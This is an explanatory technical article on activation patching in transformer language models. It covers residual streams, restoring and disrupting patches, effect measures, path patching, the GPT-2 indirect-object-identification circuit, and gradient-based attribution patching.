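# Fine-grained and temporal activation patching in transformer models

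## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. The experimenter runs the network on one input and stores some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, replaces one activation with the stored value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the replaced activation carried information the output depends on.

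Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Another technique trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Patching changes the activations themselves, so it tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter chooses how much to overwrite at once, from a whole layer to a single neuron at a single word, and this choice can greatly affect the result.

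### The parts of a transformer

Most of the language models that researchers patch are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" has 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma, and a competent model continues it with "Mary". Some words are split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four.

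The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Layers only ever add to the vectors. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have put out. Write h(l, i) for the residual stream at position i after layer l. Then

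h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention and m that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream, all of them vectors shorter than the residual stream vector. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The head multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. a(l, i) is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer.

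The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are its neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token.

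Much of the work on patching has used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences built like the one about John and Mary. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

### Three runs on one sentence

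The clean run uses the original sentence, and the experimenter stores the activations. For the corrupted run, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", so the right answer becomes "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but with one activation set to its stored clean value.

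Suppose the patched activation is the output of one head at the last token. Everything upstream of the head still reflects the corrupted sentence, while later components receive the head's clean output along with corrupted outputs from the other heads. If the patch restores the answer "Mary", the head's output carried information about which name to give. The run that supplies the activation is called the donor run, and the run that receives it is called the recipient run.

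*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a patch can reveal only components whose values differ between the two sentences. For example, a head that signals only that some name should come next has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if the model's prediction depends heavily on it.

For the same reason, many results of the running example are fixed in advance. The sentences differ only at the tenth token, and no position uses information from later ones, so the first nine positions hold identical values in both runs. Of the 2,016 combinations of head and position (144 × 14), only the 720 at the last five positions can show any effect. Two patches are also bound to succeed completely, so an experiment can only discover something from the patches between them. One restores the token vector at position ten, which turns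 the corrupted input back into the clean one. The other restores the residual stream at position fourteen after the last layer, from which the model computes its prediction.

### Where the method came from

The procedure has roots in three pieces of work from 2020 to 2022. One of these, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020), adapted it from a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%.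 To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, called the same operation an interchange intervention and used it to test whether the language model BERT implements a small algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm finds how the two words that differ between the sentences are related (every elm is a tree) and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". If a vector in BERT stores that relation, swapping the vector between two examples should flip the answer exactly when the algorithm predicts a flip. They considered 36 combinations of layer and token, picked the most promising one and ran about 7 million swaps there.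 The largest group they found in which BERT matched the algorithm on every swap within the group contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) developed this approach further. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the three runs in their present form in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and named the method causal tracing. They corrupted the subject of factual sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

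### Sites and grain

A patch's site is the place where it replaces a value, specified by up to four coordinates: component, layer, token position and time step. The time step is unnecessary for a single pass over the sentence about John and Mary, but it matters when a component runs more than once, as it does when a model generates text token by token and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache.

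The grain of a patch is how much of the network it replaces, and a coarse patch is a set of fine patches applied together. For example, replacing the outputs of all twelve heads in layer 9 at the last token also replaces that layer's attention output at that token, because the attention output is the sum of the head outputs. Similarly, patching one head across the whole sentence means patching it at each of the 14 positions. The residual stream at a given position and layer l contains every earlier contribution at that position, but patching it affects only the computation after layer l. The patch therefore replaces all of those contributions for later layers, but doesn't change the information that earlier layers had already copied from them to other positions.

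The effects of changing individual heads need not add up to the effect of changing them all at once. Vig and colleagues compared the two for gender bias and found that they differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% in the models they studied. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads together matched the effect of changing all 144, since most of the others contributed little and many worked in the opposite direction. The method does not guarantee this near-additivity, which can fail even in a network with two inputs.

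### Measuring the effect

The patching effect is the change in some measure of the output between the unpatched recipient run and the patched run. Zhang and Nanda define three versions for a clean value put into a corrupted run. In the running example, the simplest uses the probability of the right answer:

probability effect = P(Mary) in the patched run − P(Mary) in the corrupted run

Another uses the logit difference, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John), and divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

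normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

This equals 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference. It can fall below 0, if the patch pushes the model further towards "John", or rise above 1.

The last version compares whole probability distributions by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P, Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as Q departs from P:

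KL effect = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, patched)

Take a toy model whose entire vocabulary is "Mary", "John" and "the", with invented logits:

| Run | Logits for Mary, John, the | P(Mary) | Logit difference | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 1, 2 | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1, 4, 2 | 0.04 | −3 | 2.41 |
| Patched | 2, 3, 2 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.99 |

The probability effect is 0.17, which is 21% of the distance from the corrupted run to the clean one. For the same patch, the normalised logit difference is 2/6, or 33%, and the KL effect is 1.42, or 59% of the distance. Accuracy would show no effect, because "John" still has the highest score.

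The figures differ because the measures weigh the same change differently. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so a logit gain looks small when the probability starts very low. KL divergence is very large when a distribution gives almost no probability to a likely answer, so even a modest recovery reduces it substantially. The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree, but they warn that a patch can also raise it merely by damaging the model, since damage often lowers the logit of "John", the answer the corrupted run favours. The choice of measure, like the choice between swapping a word and adding noise, can change which components appear important.

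### Restoring and disrupting patches

The patches so far have been restoring patches, which insert a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the clean value at one site is enough to bring the behaviour back. A disrupting patch inserts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. Its effect is the share of the logit difference that disappears, (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted). Most papers call restoring "denoising" and disrupting "noising".

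A disrupting patch replaces a component's value with its value from the donor run, whereas ablation deletes the component, often by setting its output to zero. Suppose the value is 5.5 in the donor run and 5 in the recipient run. Patching shifts it by 0.5, while setting it to zero shifts it by 5. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other, so a component can have a large effect when deleted and almost none when patched.

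Restoring and disrupting patches can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy networks in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which alone determines the output. Let A and B both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the AND network, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, while in the OR network C is 1 if at least one input is 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a case in which C sums its inputs, scaled here so that each contributes one half.

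| Network | Restore A only | Restore A and B | Disrupt A only | Disrupt A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

B behaves just as A does. In the AND network, restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted and C stays at 0, but disrupting A alone turns C off. In the OR network, restoring A alone turns C on, but disrupting it has no effect because B is still clean. The summing network is the only one where restoring and disrupting A have effects of the same size, and where the effects of the single patches add up to the effect of the joint patch.

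Patching components in sequence and keeping some of the changes does not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a search that applies restoring patches to an AND network one at a time. Restoring A does not change the output, so the search discards A as irrelevant but leaves it at its clean value. Restoring B then recovers the output, and the search reports B alone. If it had started with B, it would have reported A alone.

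Real models contain both patterns. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that take over when the usual ones are knocked out. This is roughly an OR network, though the backup heads compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70% compensation, which leaves enough of an effect to detect. Chen and colleagues looked for both patterns systematically, using each kind of patch to search GPT-2 small for important connections. Among connections found only by disrupting patches, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, as in an AND network. Among those found only by restoring patches, removing one did little, as in an OR network. The OR-like connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while the AND-like ones typically came from heads with different functions. This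 sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections; otherwise, some connections whose effects simply add up are put in the wrong group.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Restoring A in the OR network shows that A is sufficient for the output when everything else is corrupted. It does not show that A is necessary, and in this network A is not. Disrupting A in the AND network shows that A is necessary when everything else is clean, but A cannot produce the output by itself. Neither kind of patch can therefore replace the other, and a null result from either one is weak evidence that a component plays no part. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to the effect measure, because the effect of patching one component already includes its interactions with the others. They studied GPT-2's circuit for the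 John-and-Mary task, which is the set of components researchers propose as its mechanism, and found that components whose importance depends on the state of others could appear too important or not appear at all.

When a computation spans several layers, a successful restoring patch can identify a component that carries the result but miss the earlier components that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring the head alone does not help, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already contains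 the result of the earlier steps.

The obvious remedy is to patch in both directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) endorses this as a practical step, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends adding ablations, patches of unrelated states as controls, and tests on new examples. A site that passes the patching test in both directions is sufficient and necessary for the difference between those two inputs, but other sites may be too. In the running example, the token vector at position ten and the final residual stream at position fourteen both pass perfectly in each direction, but this does not show how GPT-2 gets from the repeated name to "Mary".

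## Patching heads, neurons and the connections between them

Researchers trace how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" by patching smaller parts of the model, such as one head instead of a layer's whole attention output, one neuron instead of a whole MLP, or one of the vectors that determine where a head attends. The finest patches change only what one component sends to another.

### From a layer to a single vector

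The attention and MLP contributions that each layer adds to the residual stream are themselves sums. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the formulas. For layer l and position i, they amount to

a(l, i) = Σ z(k, i) W(k), summed over the heads k of the layer

m(l, i) = Σ s(n, i) w(n), summed over the neurons n of the layer

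Here z(k, i) is head k's weighted average of value vectors, and W(k) is the matrix that multiplies it. In the MLP, the activation s(n, i) of neuron n multiplies a fixed vector w(n). Replacing one z or one s changes one term of the sum. If a neuron's activation is 2 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run, the patch adds 3w(n) to the residual stream at that position.

A head's z has parts of its own. With query q, key k and value v,

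z(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j), summed over positions j up to i

where the weights A(i, j) come from applying a softmax to the products q(i)·k(j), scaled by the square root of the vectors' length. Each of these quantities is a possible site:

| Patch | Value replaced | What the model recomputes first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | a(l, i) | The MLP of the same layer at position i |
| MLP output | m(l, i) | The next layer |
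| One head | z(k, i) | The attention output, with the other heads' terms unchanged |
| One neuron | s(n, i) | The MLP output, with the other neurons' terms unchanged |
| Query | q(i) | The head's attention weights at position i |
| Key | k(j) | The head's attention weights at position j and all later positions |
| Value | v(j) | The head's output at position j and all later positions, with the weights unchanged |

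In every case, the model then recomputes everything downstream of the patch. Patching a head does not change the other heads in the same layer, because they all receive the same input and none receives another's output.

A query patch changes where a head attends from one position. A key patch changes how strongly later positions attend to one position, and a value patch changes what they receive from it. In the running example, the first "John" and "Mary" come before the sentences diverge, so their keys and values are identical in both runs. If a head at the last token attends to "Mary" in one run and to "John" in the other, a query patch can reproduce the switch, but key and value patches at those two names cannot.

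### Why experimenters patch z

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual form of attention, which joins the z vectors of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. In this form, the model never computes each head's contribution to the residual stream separately, but each z vector is a slice of the joined vector, so an experimenter can overwrite one slice before the multiplication. Because the multiplication is linear, this has the same effect as replacing that head's contribution to the residual stream. The slice is also smaller than a residual stream vector, with 256 numbers instead of 2,304 in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google.

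Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. This makes keys and values harder to isolate. Gemma 2-2B has eight query heads and four sets of keys and values per layer, so patching one key changes the attention of two heads. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, 32 query heads share eight sets, so the same patch affects four heads. The software library TransformerLens gives every query head its own copy of the key and value matrices, which allows a patch to affect only one head. But the patched copy then differs from the copies used by the other heads in the group, which can never happen in the original model. Patching z avoids this problem because each query head has its own z.

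### Heads that carry a rule

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched z in these three models to study how they learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each example is a triple of arbitrary words. Under the rule ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The prompt ends after the second word of a new triple. On ABA, Gemma is right 99% of the time after ten examples, 17% after one, and 1% after none.

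Yang and colleagues had earlier sorted the heads involved into three stages. Abstraction heads, at the third word of each example, convert the words into variables. Induction heads, at the end of the prompt, continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads at the same position turn the predicted variable back into a word. Wessel found the heads of each stage by patching one head at a time between contrasting prompts. Prompts that differed in the rule but had the same answer word identified the abstraction and induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, Wessel kept the rule and changed the answer word.

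Wessel then took the z vectors of these heads from a prompt with ten examples and put them into prompts with one example or none. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ABA, in percent.

| Heads patched | Gemma, no examples | Gemma, one example | Llama, one example | Qwen, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Induction | 31.0 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction, shuffled-token donor | 23.0 | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
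| Retrieval | 17.5 | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All stages | 56.0 | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5 | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

For Gemma without examples, "all stages" means seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of 208 heads in the model. The abstraction heads are not included because the prompt contains no third words for them to act on. The prompt also doesn't specify which rule to follow, so the output depends on the donor. Given the same two words, the model produces the first with an ABA donor and the second with an ABB donor.

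The random-head control replaces the activations of the same number of heads from outside the circuit. This lowered Gemma's accuracy, so inserting activations from a ten-example prompt does not help at every location. In Llama, the control raised accuracy by seven points, compared with 35 points for the circuit's heads.

A second worry is that the patch may simply copy the answer word, which the donor run has already computed. Wessel argues that pure copying would raise accuracy to the donor's 99%, whereas patching retrieval heads alone reached 67% with one example. This is not decisive, since incomplete copying would also fall short of 99%. The shuffled-token donor is a better test because it follows the same rule with entirely different words, so it contains no answer word to copy. With one example, patching induction heads from this donor kept all of the gain in Llama, 69% of it in Gemma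 and 52% in Qwen. The induction heads therefore carry the rule itself, and in Gemma and Qwen they also carry some information about particular words.

The choice of contrast can also separate heads that contribute to what looks like a single skill. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) corrupted prompts by replacing the example translations either with correct translations into a mixture of languages or with unrelated sentences in the right language. Fewer than 1% of heads had markedly larger effects than the rest under either corruption, and the two groups were mostly different. In Gemma-3-12B, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either corruption were in the top 5% for both. Using only one corruption would therefore have missed many of the heads involved in translation.

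### Queries, keys and values in two training curricula

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) used query, key and value patches to compare models that had learned the same two tasks in different orders. The two-layer transformers were given four strings of five symbols, each followed by a label, and had to label a fifth. The label is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task. The model has to infer the task from the four labelled examples.

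Balanced training mixed the two tasks equally throughout, while imbalanced training began with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to equal shares. All 100 models with imbalanced training learned to solve both tasks on new strings, but only 22 of 100 with balanced training did. The comparison uses only successful models.

The corrupted prompt relabels the four examples according to the other task but leaves every string unchanged. Bruijns and colleagues restored the clean queries, keys or values of the whole second attention layer, alone and in every combination. They also restored the input to the second MLP. The table shows the percentage of the lost accuracy that each patch recovered.

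| Restored in the second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Keys | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Values | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Keys and values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MLP input | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Adding the queries to any of these attention patches made no difference. In balanced models, patching the keys alone recovers nearly everything in both tasks, so in both the examples act by determining where the layer attends. In imbalanced models, copy-first depends more on the keys and copy-last more on the MLP. The effects of separate patches are also not additive. For copy-last, patching the keys alone recovers 39% and the values alone 19%, but patching both recovers 100%. The results for the two separate patches vary widely between models,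 with standard deviations of 34 and 22 points.

Bruijns and colleagues argue that the second attention layer in imbalanced models is sufficient for copy-last but not necessary. When they removed the layer by fixing its output at its average, copy-last accuracy stayed at 99.1%. Restoring the layer's keys and values in the corrupted run brought copy-last back completely. In their account, the first attention layer already writes the answer into the residual stream, where the second MLP reads it, but the second attention layer can also perform copy-last.

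The ablation figures suggest a simpler account, which is that without the layer these models copy the last symbol by default. Removing the layer cut copy-first accuracy to 2.1%. A model that always copied the last symbol would score about 2% on copy-first, because the strings are random draws from 50 symbols and the first and last symbols match 2% of the time.

In the corrupted run, the second attention layer reads examples that indicate copy-first, which pushes the model away from its default answer, copy-last. Patching in clean keys and values removes that push, and the default answer returns. On this account, the layer does not need to be able to produce the copy-last answer itself. Ablation silences a layer, but a corrupted prompt leaves it active with the wrong information, so a patch can restore the answer just by removing that interference.

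The routes affected later training. When Bruijns and colleagues trained the models to refuse one of the tasks, balanced models also began refusing the other early in this training, while imbalanced models mostly did not. In the balanced models, patching the keys was enough to trigger a refusal, so refusal used the route that both tasks already shared.

### Patching a connection

Patching a whole component changes everything that reads its output, directly or through other components. If patching a head lowers the logit of "Mary", the head may have raised that logit itself, which is a direct effect on the output, or it may have influenced a later head that did, which is an indirect effect.

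Suppose a component A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, a later component B equals 2A, and the output is A + B. The clean output is 3. Patching the corrupted A into the clean run lowers the output to 0, so the total effect is 3. If only the output receives the corrupted A and B stays at its clean value of 2, the output is 2, so the direct effect is 1. If only B receives the corrupted A, the output is 1, so the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they don't always. If the output were A × B, the direct, indirect and total effects would all be 2.

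Path patching measures such effects by changing what a sender passes to a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to study the John-and-Mary task, known as indirect object identification. The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four forward passes, that is, four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the donor sentence and store the output of every head.
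2. Run it on the original sentence and store the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, with the sender's output replaced by its donor value and every other head held at its original output. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the second pass.

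Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs remain open, so "direct" here means "without passing through another attention head". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made the same choice when they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium. If the experimenter holds the MLPs fixed as well, the third pass reduces to arithmetic, because the residual stream is a sum. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the rule for a single connection:

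receiver's new input = its clean input − sender's clean output + sender's corrupted output

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the definition from one connection to any set of paths. It copies each component that feeds several others until every copy feeds only one. The network becomes a tree with a separate copy of the input for each path, so the experimenter can give one sentence to some paths and another to the rest. This matches Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect in causal inference. The tree serves mainly as a definition because the number of paths is enormous. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer at each of 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLPs and token positions.

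Some recent methods score connections without holding the rest of the model fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) corrupts a sender, lets all other components change in response, and copies only the receiver's altered activation into a clean run. The score includes influence that passes through intermediate heads, and the paper notes that it therefore does not establish that the two heads communicate directly.

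*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) instead restores two components together and subtracts the effect of restoring the earlier one alone. The paper interprets a large positive score as a sign that the later component passes on part of the earlier one's effect. But if the later component depends entirely on the earlier one, the score is zero, because restoring the earlier one already restores both. If the two work independently and their effects add up, the score equals the later component's own effect, even though nothing passes between them.

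The main obstacle to testing every connection is the amount of computation required. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values count separately. Gradient methods can estimate the effects of many connections at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, moving to finer ones, and using path patching last to test which components interact. Wang and colleagues limited the search by starting at the output and working backwards.

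### The indirect object identification circuit

The original inputs were sentences of the John-and-Mary type. The donor was the same sentence with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the office, Paul gave a book to", so it had no repeated name to indicate the answer. These were disrupting patches, so patching a connection that helps the model find the right name should lower the logit difference. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

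| Step | Receiver | Heads found | Name of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final residual stream at the last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
| 1 | The same | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers |
| 2 | Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| 3 | Values of the S-inhibition heads at the repeated name | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate-token heads |
| 3 | The same | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
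| 4 | Keys of the induction heads at the token after the name's first mention | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads |

A further search through the keys of the S-inhibition heads added three heads with weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction patterns. The full circuit had 26 heads, including eight backup name movers.

The heads act in the opposite order from their discovery. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the previous-token heads record at the first "and" that "John" came just before it. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to that "and". Both groups signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads copy this signal to the residual stream at the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend mostly to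 "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Patching whole heads would not have separated these roles, because corrupting the output of either a name mover or an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference. Path patching to the final residual stream showed large direct effects for only a few heads in the last layers, and the S-inhibition heads were not among them. Their effect appeared when the patched path led to the name movers' queries. Patching that path for all four S-inhibition heads at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Earlier heads affected the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values and had no significant direct effect through their queries.

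Wang and colleagues returned to whole-head patches to find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They made donor sentences that separately changed which name was repeated and where it had first appeared. Let P be 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed. Let T be 1 if the name information is original, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name, and −1 if it points to the other name. The logit difference after patching all four heads was approximately

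LD = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

Path patching located the connection, and patching from different donors showed that the heads send both kinds of information through it, though position has more than twice the effect. Reversing both signals changed the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit could therefore perform the task, but it left out part of how GPT-2 performs it.

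### Later revisions to the circuit

The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions, limiting the loss when they are wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the John-and-Mary task, it suppresses "Mary" because the name movers have predicted that name and it appears earlier in the sentence.

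To test this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression. The remainder reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, averaged over a large sample of web text. They also patched the head's paths separately and found that most of its effect on prediction error is direct. Copy suppression makes a negative head's output depend on the name movers. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, which partly hides the damage from removing the name movers.

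In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found the same groups of heads, but the negative heads played a different role. Head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model choose the correct name. In their path patching, it had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues also found that much of the circuit for the John-and-Mary task serves another task, naming the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt. The two tasks shared 78% of their most important heads. The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours. When they forced three of these heads and head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the connection found in the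 John-and-Mary task.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a larger gap by examining sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The published 26-head circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right name. Because the model seldom makes a mistake on this task, the difference barely affects an average over all sentences. Circuits from automated searches over connections reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

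Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would recover the errors, and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 169 of 225 errors (75.1%), up from 32 (14.2%), while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding 63 random combinations had a smaller effect.

Some of the restored heads change the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Others change the keys at the names, so a name mover retrieves less of the right name and a negative name mover retrieves more of it. Wang and colleagues had not searched for connections into the name movers' keys, because they expected that names so early in the sentence would carry little information about the task.

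## Estimating thousands of patches from gradients

Patching every site would remove the need to guess where to look, but each patch needs its own forward pass, and fine-grained patching involves many sites. With the start-of-text marker that experimenters often add, the John-and-Mary sentence has 15 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and each can be patched at each token, which gives 2,160 head sites and 552,960 neuron sites. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also count 32,491 connections between the model's heads, MLPs, input and output. For Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of neuron sites at 2.7 billion on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A study that averages over many sentence pairs has to run all the patches again for each pair.

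Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from gradients. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find promising sites, which the experimenter then tests with real patches.

### A straight line in place of a forward pass

Let f(x) be the output measure, for example the logit difference, when the experimenter sets a site to x in the recipient run and lets the later components recompute. If the site's value is r in the recipient run and d in the donor run, the patching effect is f(d) − f(r). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f with the straight line that touches it at r:

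f(d) − f(r) ≈ (d − r) · ∇f(r)

The gradient ∇f(r) contains one slope for each number in the activation. The estimate multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the products.

Suppose the activation has two numbers and the rest of the network multiplies them. The recipient value is (2, 3) and the donor value is (3, 5), so patching raises the measure from 6 to 15, a true effect of 9. The slopes at (2, 3) are 3 and 2, because raising either number raises the product by the increase times the other number. The estimate adds up each change times its slope, which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. If the donor value were (2.1, 3.2), the true effect would be 0.72 and the estimate 0.70. Making the change ten times smaller reduces the error a hundredfold, from 2 to 0.02.

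Three passes provide the values needed to estimate the effect of patching every site. A forward pass on the donor input stores every d, and a forward pass on the recipient input stores every r. A backward pass on the recipient input then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output measure back to the input, to compute the slopes for every activation. The estimate for each site then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

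A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so estimating patches from gradients takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total, for any number of sites. Actually patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda gives the speed-up from using gradients as 30,000-fold.

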